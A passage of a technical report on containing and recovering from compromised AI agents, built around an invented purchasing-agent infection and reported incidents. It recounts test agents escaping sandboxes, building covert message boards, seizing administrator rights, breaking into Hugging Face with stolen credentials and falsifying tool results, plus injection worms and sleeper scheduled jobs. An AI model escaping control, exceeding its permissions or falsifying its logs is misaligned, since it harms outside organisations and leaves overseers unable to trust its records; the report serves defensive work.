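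Anthropic also searched 141,000 of its own transcripts and missed a fourth incident. Searchers can miss an incident even when they have the relevant transcript, because people tend to look for the kinds of behaviour they already know about. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its searches for behaviour like that in the July attack. So, at least while the review continues, an organisation that has heard nothing from OpenAI can't conclude that OpenAI's agents never reached it.

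### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to a test and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

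On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken over the package store with administrator rights. The responders took the store offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know at that point about the message board or its significance, although responders had found it in June. The agents built a new message board on 8 July.

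At Hugging Face, too, several parts of the security system produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that nobody gave them enough priority or put them together while it was going on. Hugging Face credits the eventual detection to software that combined such signals. Both accounts could be true if the software combined them late, perhaps partly because the agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

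A verifiable history would have done little about these failures. At OpenAI, nobody doubted that the June records were authentic. The people who decided whether to continue either did not have the relevant findings or did not consider them serious enough. A signed history passed between the companies would also have had a gap at the most important point, when the agents reached Hugging Face. They got there through someone else's machine with other people's credentials, and agents that behave like this would not attach an honest account of where they came from. Hugging Face could have treated the missing history as suspicious only if it had required one from every visitor, which would be difficult for a public website.

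A more complete record within OpenAI would have made the investigation easier, and someone reading it in time could have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning with software that it claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after the attack, when it already knew the details.

A later incident suggests that an early warning may not be enough to contain an agent. California alleges that on 20 September another agent escaped from its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

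## Stopping the spread: which containment steps need the history

On day 9, C's operator can stop its own copy of P immediately, but the original P is still running on A, and the instruction has reached four agents on B. Containment means preventing these agents from doing more harm or infecting others, and it usually has to begin before anyone has finished tracing. Reid and colleagues point out that agents work at machine speed, so a failure can spread through a system before people can intervene.

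*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents and their tools, advises responders to revoke a suspect agent's credentials, block its outgoing connections, freeze its queues of pending work and save a copy of its sandbox. Responders can take these steps without knowing how the agent became compromised, but they need authority over the systems involved. According to Reid and colleagues, organisations that share a set of rules can demand only what those rules provide for from one another, and in an open environment each can protect only its own systems.

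| Step | Does it work without a history? | What it then costs | Who can do it on another platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | Yes for the agent that raised the alarm; for the others, only by halting all of them | 54 clean agents stop along with the 6 | That platform's operator |
| Cut network access | Yes | Legitimate traffic stops too | The operator of the host or network |
| Revoke credentials | Yes, given a list of what the agent holds | Everything that relies on them fails until someone issues new ones | The service that issued them, sometimes the account's owner |
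| Quarantine state | Yes, if all of it goes into quarantine | Agents lose legitimate notes and shared files | The operator that stores the state |
| Warn platforms that received handoffs | Only by warning everyone | Many needless investigations; unknown recipients still hear nothing | Anyone can warn, but only the recipient's operator can act |
| Hold or reverse actions | Holding works for pending actions; reversing mostly doesn't | All pending work waits, and some harmful actions stand | The service or business that carried out the action |

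Halting an agent does not stop what it has already set up. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes attacks in which an agent creates a scheduled job, or adds a line to a file that its owner's command shell runs at start-up. Both can take effect later without the agent. Cutting the host's network access would prevent the job from sending anything out, but responders still have to find and remove it.

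Revoking credentials can lock out agents that nobody knows about. If the operator copied P's credentials to C along with its memory, a supplier that revokes them locks out both copies, even if no one recorded the move. This would not stop Q, which has its own credentials.

Quarantine has to prevent reading as well as writing. Matsuoka recommends making shared storage read-only during an incident. On B, that would stop agents from adding to the folder, but the nine that haven't opened Q's file could still read it. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an agent, because planted text takes effect when it reaches the model.

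Warnings depend more on the history. C can tell A about P, A can find the handoff to Q in its log and tell B, and B can warn the owners of the three readers. If B didn't record reads, it has to warn the owners of all twelve agents with access. Recipients may well be unaware that anything is wrong. Matsuoka recounts that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests, and that two of the three had not noticed when Anthropic contacted them.

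In one of those incidents, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Removing such a package stops further downloads but doesn't clean the machines that already have it. Finding those machines requires a record of the downloads. Similarly, P's operator doesn't need a history to hold every unpaid order. Suppliers' records could show which orders P has already placed, but not which of them the planted instruction influenced.

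### Isolating everything before anyone understands the attack

Matsuoka argues that responders can stop such an attack without knowing where the instruction is stored or what triggers it. An agent can't delete a file that it has no permission to change, even if its memory contains an instruction to do so. He would first revoke the credentials of agents and automated processes, block outgoing connections, turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and isolate affected hosts. Operators would then rebuild the agents' state from protected sources.

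He derives this from his Order 66 scenario, which requires six conditions. The dormant instruction must exist, last until it is needed and encounter its trigger. The agents must have the authority to act and targets within reach, and no one must be able to contain the damage or recover from it in time. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the outcome. Removing one of the first three may require finding the instruction, but an operator can withdraw the agents' authority, protect targets or secure backups without finding it.

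If responders can't remove any of the six, they have to close the routes by which the attack reaches many agents, and closing one may not be enough. For example, if they block only the messages that could carry a trigger, infected agents can still pass it to one another.

These conclusions hold only if something outside the agent enforces the limits and the agent can't get around them. A list of permissions that the model interprets for itself doesn't meet this condition. The argument is mainly logical, although the laboratory result in which a sandbox broke the AgentWorm chain supports it.

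However, C has no authority to isolate agents on other platforms, so it has to persuade A and B to stop 45 agents that may have done nothing suspicious there. A record showing that the planted line came from A would give A a good reason to act. A full history would also shorten the shutdown, because the operators could release the 54 clean agents as soon as they finished the search, without having to inspect or rebuild each agent first.

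Broad isolation also requires an inventory of agents, hosts, credentials and connections. An inventory is easier to keep than a history because it only has to list these items, not what passed between them. But even broad isolation will miss anything the inventory leaves out.

### The Drift token theft of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without a password. According to a Salesloft statement quoted by CyberScoop, an intruder got into Drift's cloud environment, took the tokens and used them to read customers' data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

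None of these reports describes a change in the chat agent's behaviour, so this was theft of the agent's credentials rather than a compromise of the agent itself. But the responders faced a similar problem, because those credentials worked on many other organisations' accounts.

The intruder stole data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This cut off every customer that used the connection, whether or not the intruder had reached its data.

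When Google published the advisory on 26 August, Salesloft believed customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for the Drift Email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The first revocation had covered all of Drift's Salesforce customers but apparently left the email tokens working for another eight days.

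At least one affected company, Elastic, also received no warning. It investigated anyway because it used Drift, and it found one exposed email account. Sophos (2025) had no direct connection between Drift and Salesforce but still replaced all Drift-related secrets and revoked all related trust. It also had to ask its suppliers whether they were affected, and one of the three it listed had not answered when it published its notice. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. Some affected companies may not have said so publicly, so this count doesn't show that the other revocations were unnecessary.

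After the revocation, customers needed records to work out what the intruder had read. The intruder had deleted its query jobs, but the logs of those queries survived. It had been searching the stolen data for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud services. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those keys, so customers had to find and replace them. A customer that couldn't tell what the intruder had read would have had to replace every secret stored in its Salesforce records.

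Salesloft also isolated Drift's systems, took the application offline and replaced its credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, confirmed that Drift's systems were separate from the rest of Salesloft's. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that Salesloft then restored the connection between its main product and Salesforce. Drift was still offline around 11 September, about three weeks after the first revocation.

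### How much of the spread responders have to block

Complete isolation isn't always possible, but an outbreak can end without it. Suppose that each infected agent would infect R others on average, and that responders block a fraction b of its onward contacts. Each agent then infects R(1 − b) others, and the outbreak shrinks if this is below one:

b > 1 − 1/R

In the invented incident, Q reached three agents through the folder, so we assume each infected agent infects three others (R = 3). To stop the spread, responders must block more than two thirds of onward contacts. If the history covers only half of those contacts and responders block only that half, each infected agent still infects 1.5 others on average and the spread continues. Blocking 70% lowers the average to 0.9.

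Even if each infected agent directly infects only 0.9 others on average, the outbreak ends slowly. Each infected agent leads to an average of nine more infections in total (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on). Six infected agents would lead to 54, as many as there are clean agents in the incident, although the real number would be lower because clean agents would become scarce. If responders blocked 90% of contacts, the six would lead to fewer than three more infections.

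The calculation assumes that all infected agents behave alike, that blocked contacts are as dangerous as open ones, that an agent doesn't switch to another route when one closes, and that plenty of clean agents remain to infect. Real channels differ a great deal. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, points out that if every agent reads every post in a forum, one infected agent contacts all the others, so R grows with the number of agents. In the forum it analyses, even the most resistant current model it considers passes the threshold once there are more than ten agents. Responders can remove many contacts at once by closing such a forum, without knowing who read what.

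Nobody has measured R for agents in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues modelled the spread of AgentWorm, assuming that each agent has five contacts and that operators clean 5% of infected agents in each cycle of interaction. They estimated R at 21 to 32, so stopping the spread would require blocking 95–97% of contacts. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, 37–58% of all agents would still be infected in the long run. In this type of model, the long-run infected share equals 1 − 1/R, which is also the share of contacts that must be blocked to stop growth. Blocking slightly more than 37–58% of contacts would therefore end the outbreak.

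Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning can't contain the spread by itself. Going by their figures, it could if operators cleaned about four in five infected agents per cycle, but this would be hard. The model assumes that all agents are equally well connected and uses laboratory success rates, so its values of R are only a rough guide.

Platforms don't always have to act together to stop an infection. In Matsuoka's invented example of two groups of agents, isolating messages, quarantining imported content, locking the configuration and removing infected agents faster cut overall growth per generation from 1.092 to 0.381. Growth would fall to 0.62 if only the well-connected group had these controls and to 0.81 if only the more isolated group did, so either group's operator could stop it alone. One operator is enough here because growth was barely above one without the controls.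 If the infection could sustain itself within one platform, no action on the other would end it.

### Preventing planted text from coming back

Responders can also let agents keep communicating but prevent planted text from causing dangerous actions. Zha and Wang first tested whether ordinary permissions were enough. When they turned off messaging in one framework, the attack persisted in the agent's files but did not spread. When they turned off file writing instead, it spread but did not persist. Turning off both prevented the attack from spreading or persisting, but the agent could no longer do its normal work. They don't report how many times they tested each setting.

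Turning off messaging is therefore useful in an emergency, even if nobody knows where the instruction came from. But it leaves the agent infected, and it would not have protected the other agents on B, because Q passed the instruction on through a folder.

Zha and Wang's own defence, RTW-A, uses software outside the model to label untrusted content and limit what the agent can do with it.

| Content | What RTW-A does |
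|---|---|
| Core configuration, such as identity and policy files | Prevents the agent from changing it; updates come from an administrator |
| Ordinary working files | Lets the agent write them, but not read tainted ones back while it can take high-risk actions |
| Long-term memory | Keeps new notes apart and admits only structured entries that meet fixed rules on source, scope, authority and lifetime |
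| Web pages, emails and messages from other agents | Lets the agent read them, then withholds high-risk actions |

The rule for working files concerns the order of reads and writes. If W is again an untrusted write to a file and R a read that exposes the model to it, the only permitted sequences are

R\* W\*

where the asterisk means any number, including none. The agent can read the file as often as it likes until untrusted content enters it, but not afterwards. In practice the software applies this only while the agent can take high-risk actions, so an agent that gives up those actions can still read the file. Only a check outside the model, or a fresh start with an empty context, restores them.

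Zha and Wang prove that, under this defence, attacker-controlled content cannot get from an untrusted write to an exposed read and then to a high-risk action, however many files or agents it passes through. If the planted text comes back from a file, an untrusted write must have come before the read, so the software refuses the read. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, the software can't refuse it, because the agent has to read incoming mail, so the software marks the model's whole context as contaminated and refuses high-risk actions. Anything the agent then writes gets a taint label, so the model can't read it back later with full permissions.

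The proof assumes that the software controls every exposed read and every high-risk action, and that labels survive restarts and file renames. It also assumes that the software can tell verified clean files from external ones at the start, and that only something outside the model can remove a label. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, but it is harder to tell whether real agents meet them. For example, the first assumption fails if an agent can run a shell command that opens a file directly without the software detecting it.

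In the proof, the software refuses all high-risk actions after contamination, but the design lets a user approve them, so a user who approves the wrong action can complete the attack. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one framework and have not yet published how much it slows the agent down.

### Content that arrives without a trusted history

When P's files reached C on day 4, C had no record of where each line came from. If C had used this defence and labelled all the files clean, P would have read the planted line with its full powers, and the guarantee would have failed. Labelling only some of the files clean would have carried the same risk unless C had evidence about those particular files. To keep the guarantee, C would have had to treat everything it couldn't verify as tainted, which meant all of P's state.

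P could then work without its memory, or load the memory and lose the ability to take high-risk actions on its own. In the second case, it could compare suppliers' offers and draft an order, but it would need approval to place the order, write to a supplier or pass a task to another agent. This is less drastic than halting P, but it removes much of the benefit of having a purchasing agent.

If C received a history with labels it could trust, it could limit its restrictions on P to the times when P used outside material. The gain might still be small. A purchasing agent constantly reads suppliers' websites and emails, and once it has read one, Zha and Wang's defence marks everything the agent writes as tainted until its context is cleared. After a few weeks, even a complete and accurate history could mark most of P's memory as tainted. To be more useful, the history would also have to show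 which entries a user or an outside check had approved.

### Provenance gates

Maloyan and Namiot propose a similar defence that checks the sources behind each action. In their main example, an agent saves a summary of an email that recommends a daily health check and includes an attacker's web address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to that address. A check on who gave the order would find nothing wrong, because the order came from the owner.

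The weakest version of their defence gives the model the source of its information and a warning to be careful. In a small trial, a model that had received OpenClaw's own security warning still created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts, and in 7 of 10 in a two-stage version. They don't name the model, and the trial covers only one scenario, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a warning.

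They therefore put a gate outside the model. Before a consequential action α, such as sending a message or creating a scheduled job, the software collects the sources of everything that contributed to it. This includes everything the model has seen since the session began, apart from material that a labelled summary has replaced. The gate allows the action only if every contributor has a recorded source and

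Π(α) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved α

where Π(α) is the set of sources and T is the set that the owner trusts. The owner gives approval on a separate device that the model can't use. Each approval covers one exact action, including its target, and works only once.

The gate blocks an action if any contributor has no recorded source, even if the owner approves the action. P could then take no consequential action on C until C had assigned a source to all of its state. C could label everything as coming from A. If C's owner trusted A, the gate would then let the planted line through. If the owner didn't trust A, they would have to approve every consequential action. The gate would work as intended only if A's labels still identified the document P had read on day 0.

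Maloyan and Namiot also prove that every action that passes the gate has only trusted sources or a fresh approval from the owner for that exact action. Their proof relies on seven assumptions, including that the software sees every relevant read and write, that the model can't edit the source labels, and that nobody can forge or reuse an approval. They don't assume that the owner approves wisely. In their example, the owner has just asked for the health check and might approve it without noticing the address. They acknowledge that people may overlook such details in long requests.

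An optional extra layer gives each skill a signed list of the actions it may attempt, so a skill that rewrites itself can't give itself more permissions. The published code passes its 42 tests, but it has only five of the ten planned checkpoints. Those five cover job scheduling and run against stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet deployed the defence, tested it against an attacker who adapts to it, or measured how much ordinary work it would block.

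Both defences treat everything in the model's context as a possible influence, so they will often restrict honest agents. Zha and Wang's design lets an agent recover its powers after a reset or an outside check. Maloyan and Namiot's design lets the owner approve a single action without changing the agent's labels, but an agent that places fifty orders a day could need fifty approvals. Neither pair has tested whether labels survive when an agent or task moves to a platform with a different operator.

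## Cleaning the agent's state and letting it run again

Containment stops the six agents but leaves the instruction in their files. Responders have to remove it before restarting any of them, preferably without losing what the agents have legitimately learned. P's memory may include payment terms and past disputes with suppliers that nobody has recorded elsewhere.

### Why deleting the planted line is not enough

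After nine days of working with the planted line in its memory, P may have repeated the instruction in a summary, built it into a skill and added it to a list of pending tasks, each time in different words. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where one memory can leave derivatives, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons drawn from experience and shared stores. If responders delete only the original line, P can pick up the instruction again from any of these.

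Searching P's memory after the cleanup is a weak check, because an instruction that no longer turns up in searches may still be in a summary that P opens later. The survey describes a benchmark, MemCut, that distinguishes what an agent retrieves in ordinary use from what a reader can recover directly from the surviving files.

Each kind of state also needs its own reset. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records with a known source and restoring start-up files from signed copies that the agent can't change. Responders should reinstall skills, replace every credential the skills could reach, and clear the current conversation. They also have to quarantine the document P read on day 0, or even a clean P may open it and store the same line again.

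Another infected agent can also undo the cleaning without targeting P, as Zha and Wang point out. Suppose responders clean P but miss one infected agent that still has contact with it. If each contact passes on the instruction with probability p, the chance of reinfection after k contacts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an infection rate of 17% per encounter for payloads stored outside SOUL.md and 55% for payloads in SOUL.md. Five contacts would reinfect P with a probability of 61% at the lower rate and 98% at the higher one. Real rates are probably lower for agents with other work to do. Even so, responders should keep handoffs closed until they have cleaned the shared folder and every agent on their list.

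### Three ways to clean an agent

| Method | What responders need to know | What the agent loses | How the instruction could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove selected entries | Which entries are malicious, and everything derived from them | Little, if the list is right | Responders missed a derivative |
| Restore a snapshot | When the instruction first entered the agent's state | Everything learned since the snapshot | The snapshot was already infected |
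| Rebuild from a trusted baseline | That the baseline is clean | Everything learned since deployment | The agent meets the document or an infected peer again |

Selective removal is meant to minimize loss, but it often damages other memories. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested it on 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. The repair removed the poisoned memory in 86.3% of cases and left the rest of the memory intact in 62.5%, but it did both in only 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, it removed the poisoned memory but also damaged useful ones.

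Results depend heavily on how responders pick the entries. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score was

RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

where ER measures how much poison the procedure removed, UR how much useful memory it kept, RR how well it prevented the poison from re-emerging, and H is the harmonic mean. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored best, at 0.64, the same as a procedure that achieved 80% on each measure. A set of content detectors scored only 0.036, because they look for typical attack wording and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. The test was small, and the winning procedure relied on the format's own record of sources.

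Deleting by source would suit P badly, because a purchasing agent learns most of what it knows from suppliers' emails and websites. To remove only what came from one document, responders need a record of what P derived from it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a repair procedure on such a record. It starts from memories that someone has already identified as faulty and follows the recorded links to every claim, plan, action and memory that depended on them. It then keeps an affected item v if

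some source of v lies outside F ∪ A

where F is the set of faulty memories and A is everything reachable from them. For example, if P noted a supplier's delivery day and cited both the poisoned document and the supplier's invoice, the invoice would save the note. The procedure deletes the faulty memories, sets aside unsupported derivatives, and reruns only the steps needed for a corrected answer.

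In 150 test cases, this method gave a correct answer 85.3% of the time, against 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept every benign memory. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, against 12.1% for the alternative. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rerunning only selected steps. It may also happen because the software keeps any item with at least one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the item. The software also sets aside a derived memory only if it repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or date, so a reworded instruction without such a detail would stay active.

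A coarse record causes the opposite problem, because cleaning then removes too much. The long-term memory survey describes LinEra, a system that encrypts memories so that deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. LinEra counts everything the model could see when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model processed four turns at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8%. If P summarises each working day all at once, removing everything derived from one document could erase most of its memory.

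### When state changes form

These repairs fail if the record of a memory's source is lost when the memory is converted into another form. For example, a web page's instruction may appear in a summary as the user's own. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found few tested methods for preserving a memory's source and permissions through such a change.

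AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark in their review, tested structured labels that specify what each memory may authorise. The labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero across 350 pairs of cases, and success on authorised tasks hardly changed. Such labels would limit the harm from a derivative that responders missed, but would not help them find it. The benchmark did not test repair.

Skills need a similar link to their origins. The long-term memory survey describes a system that records which past runs support each part of a skill. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system withdraws the skill from search until it has been repaired. With such a link, deleting the events of day 0 would also withdraw any skill that P had built on them.

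### Choosing a restore point

Suppose each platform saves its agents' state and shared folders every night and keeps the last 14 snapshots. A full history shows when the instruction reached each agent, and the best restore point is the last snapshot before that.

| State to restore | When the instruction arrived | Last clean snapshot | Infected snapshots on day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P on A | Day 0 | Night before day 0 | 9 of 14 |
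| Q on B | Day 2 | Night of day 1 | 7 of 14 |
| Shared folder and its three readers on B | Day 6 | Night of day 5 | 3 of 14 |
| P on C | Day 4, in the copied memory | None on C | 5 of 5 |

A's last clean snapshot of P will be deleted on the night of day 13, when the 14 newest snapshots will all date from day 0 or later. Responders should therefore suspend automatic snapshot deletion as soon as C raises the alarm. If the instruction had stayed dormant until day 14, even responders with a perfect history would have found that the clean snapshot had already been deleted.

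With the history, A restores P from the night before day 0 and re-enters the work that didn't depend on the poisoned document. A can't just copy P's later notes, because the planted line may have influenced any of them. It is safer to go back to the original sources, such as a supplier's email for a new delivery date or the owner's message for a budget change. If P concluded during those days that a certain supplier was the most reliable, and nothing else supports this, A should leave that conclusion out.

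The restored P also has no record of nine days of purchases, so it might order the same goods again. A should give it a list of completed orders from the suppliers' records before it resumes. In Zhao and Zhao's design, the software records each intended action with a unique key before carrying it out. A service that recognises the key can refuse a repeat. If a service can neither recognise keys nor let the software check past actions, the software stops when it is unsure whether an action has already happened, to avoid repeating it. The record of intended actions has to be kept outside the snapshot, or restoring P would erase it.

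An old snapshot can also bring back information that someone has since deleted or withdrawn. In simplified form, the long-term memory survey requires that

rollback(M, t₀) = D(M₀)

where M is the current memory, M₀ is the memory as it was at the restore point t₀, and D applies every deletion and change of permission since then. If P's owner stopped using a supplier on day 3, the restored P must not treat that supplier as approved. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of how memory systems enforce such withdrawals, suggests checking whether each record is still valid before the agent sees it. This could catch an entry that the restoration had wrongly revived.

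Without a history, C knows only that its copy of P and all five of its snapshots are infected. If someone recognises the planted line and A agrees to help, A can search its own snapshots for the line. A would find it in the snapshot from the night of day 0 but not in the one from the night before. This crude history is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the earlier snapshot is clean. The instruction could already have been there in other words, or P could have read a different malicious document a week before. An operator that can't accept this risk, perhaps because P makes large payments, has to rebuild P from a trusted baseline. P then loses everything it has learned since deployment, including what it learned long before day 0.

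Memory systems differ in how much of this they support. According to the long-term memory survey, the published description of Mem0 specifies no dedicated rollback procedure, while that of MemOS includes versions, snapshots and rollback. Some of the survey's authors also worked on MemOS. A third system, ChronoMem, can select and restore a snapshot of the whole memory but does not reverse actions taken outside that memory.

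Restoring several agents together is harder. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, found almost no research on rollback across several agents, and no measurements of how long recovery takes or how much recent state it loses. In the incident, if a reader were restored to day 5 and Q to day 1, the reader might have messages from Q that Q has no record of sending. B would have to find such mismatches itself and decide which side to correct.

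### Which copy of P may continue

Both copies of P have the same name and the same memory up to day 4, so these can't be used to decide which copy should continue. Zhao and Zhao argue that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. Under their rule, at most one cooperating copy has authority to continue, and a trusted human custodian decides which. In the incident, the custodian would be P's owner, the organisation it buys for, because the operators of A and C can each stop only the copy on their own platform.

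Only A has a clean snapshot, so the owner has good reason to continue P there and retire the copy on C. If the owner needs P on C, A can restore it first and then move it properly. In Zhao and Zhao's protocol, the software on A would stop P from taking new work, raise an authority number and save its state. C would check the saved state, load it and continue under a higher number. A's copy would then stay blocked even if it reconnected, and it could restart only after a decision that no copy was active on C. In their supervised tests, all seven agents moved to another host and back, and none of the copies left behind would run. The tests did not include a detached copy that ignored the rules.

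The system that receives an action has to check the authority number, because a time limit would not be enough to keep a retired copy out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) considers leases, which give a program a fixed time to work on a task before the system may assign it to another program. If the first program is paused, it may resume after its lease has expired and carry on as before. If the restored P has number 2 and the retired copy has number 1, a purchasing system that checks the number would refuse every order with number 1. Orders with number 2 would still go through the usual checks, because a current number doesn't show that an order is correct.

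Most suppliers would probably not check such a number, so the owner would have to revoke the credentials the two copies share and issue new ones only to P on A. A should also store the authority number outside P's snapshots. Otherwise, restoring P's memory could also restore an old number, and the restored P could be mistaken for the retired copy.

C's backups could also bring back the retired copy, since an automatic recovery after a server failure might start it from one of the five infected snapshots. C should exclude those snapshots from recovery but not delete them immediately. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-evolving agents recommends quarantining suspect state and recording what was derived from it before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

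### Testing P before it returns to work

A should first check that everything in P's files matches either the restored snapshot or the list of facts that A re-entered. A should also confirm that the old credentials no longer work, that the poisoned document is in quarantine and that B has cleaned its agents and folder.

The second check concerns behaviour. The long-term memory survey defines successful forgetting by a limit on how often test questions still bring out the deleted content:

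Pr(q exposes X) ≤ ε

Here X is the deleted content, q is a question from a stated set, and ε is a limit chosen before the test. The survey recommends asking about X directly, in paraphrase, by association and over several turns. For P, the set should also include purchasing tasks that might trigger the instruction. If P passes 60 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 5%, with 95% confidence.

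A should run the same tests on an isolated copy of P from day 8, because a pass means little unless an infected agent would fail. If that copy also passes, the tests are not sensitive enough. A should also test an untouched copy from the night before day 0. If its results differ from those of the restored P, the re-entered facts may have brought back some of the infection.

An agent with an empty memory could easily pass these tests, so P should also be tested on whether it can do its job. The survey suggests setting tasks that depend on memory and requiring a score that the agent couldn't reach with its memory turned off. Chen and colleagues add that testing should continue after the agent starts learning again, since a surviving derivative may take effect only later. During the first weeks, the owner could let P draft orders but require a person to approve them.

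Even then, a pass covers only the state and triggers that the responders knew to check. Chen and colleagues want the recovery report to list the stores and derivatives that responders checked, the tests they ran, and anything they could not reach. If B refuses to open its records, A's report has to list Q and the three readers as unchecked. P may then return clean and pick up the instruction again from Q's next message. A pass also doesn't reverse anything the agents did while infected, so the owner still has to dispute any fraudulent orders with the suppliers.

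## Keeping a history that another platform can check

Responders needed records from day 0 at almost every step, from tracing the instruction to choosing a snapshot. C discovered this on day 9, too late to create them. The three platforms would have had to record their agents' actions as they happened, in a form that another operator could check without having to trust P or A.

### What to record

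*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what an incident report on a compromised agent should cover. It emphasizes the model's full input at each step, because that input may exist only while the agent is running. Memory that the agent can write to has to be saved in full, while read-only memory needs only a version number. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers log the model and each part of the harness separately, so that investigators can tell which went wrong.

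| Event | What to record | Use in P's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Full input, reply, model version and settings | Shows whether the planted line was in the input when P acted |
| Tool call | Tool and version, arguments, result, account used | Shows P reading the document on day 0 |
| Memory write | Old text, new text and source | Connects the planted line to the document |
| Message to another agent | Sender, recipient and content | Shows the exact wording that reached Q |
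| Delegated task | Who first asked for it and which permissions went with it | Connects Q's work to P |
| Export or import of state | Digest of each file, sending and receiving platform | Shows the copy from A to C |

The first five rows match the points at which HANSARD, an architecture proposed by Sardianos and colleagues, would record activity. The last row covers copies that an operator makes by hand, which the other five would miss. Reads of the shared folder on B would appear as tool calls if agents can open the folder only through a tool.

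The record should show what an agent did as well as what it had permission to do, in terms that a person can interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a log of a web agent is much more useful if it records a click on the "approve" button rather than just a click somewhere on the page. For a purchase, Ezell and colleagues would also save the contents of the shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

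### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it, as OpenAI's agents did with some tool results in the July 2026 incident. HANSARD would therefore use separate programs, called witnesses, to do the recording, with their signing keys stored in protected hardware. The witnesses don't follow instructions in the content they record, so planted text can't make them leave something out.

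Each witness numbers its entries, so an operator who receives entries 41, 42 and 44 knows that 43 is missing. This reveals the removal of a numbered entry, but not an action that bypassed every witness. A dishonest operator who controls a witness could also stop it from numbering an entry.

Before an agent starts work, its operator would publish a signed list of the channels it records and the channels it knows it doesn't record. If C later asked B who had read the shared folder, this list would show whether B had lost that record or had never promised to keep it. HANSARD could also raise an alert when an agent stores untrusted content in memory without any recorded check, as P did on day 0. Nobody has measured how many false alerts this would produce.

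### Chaining the records

A hash function H computes the digest, or hash, of any data. With a good one, nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data that give the same value. In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

The table shows four records from A, hashed with a toy function that is easy to check by hand. A number stands for each record, and the hash is the last three digits of 31 × (previous hash) + (record number), starting from h₀ = 500. A real chain would use a function such as SHA-256, because anyone could forge records that match the toy function's hashes.

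| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash after a change to record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. P reads the document | 412 | 912 | 912 |
| 2. P stores a line from the document | 275, changed to 519 | 547 | 791 |
| 3. P hands a task to Q | 630 | 587 | 151 |
| 4. An operator copies P's state to C | 158 | 355 | 839 |

Suppose someone on A changes record 2 so that the planted line seems to come from P's owner. If the old hash is still next to it, a checker will calculate 791, find 547 and know that something has changed. The forger can replace 547 with 791, but then record 3 no longer matches its hash. If the forger recalculates every later hash too, the chain is consistent again but ends with 839. Only someone who knows that it used to end with 355 can detect the change.

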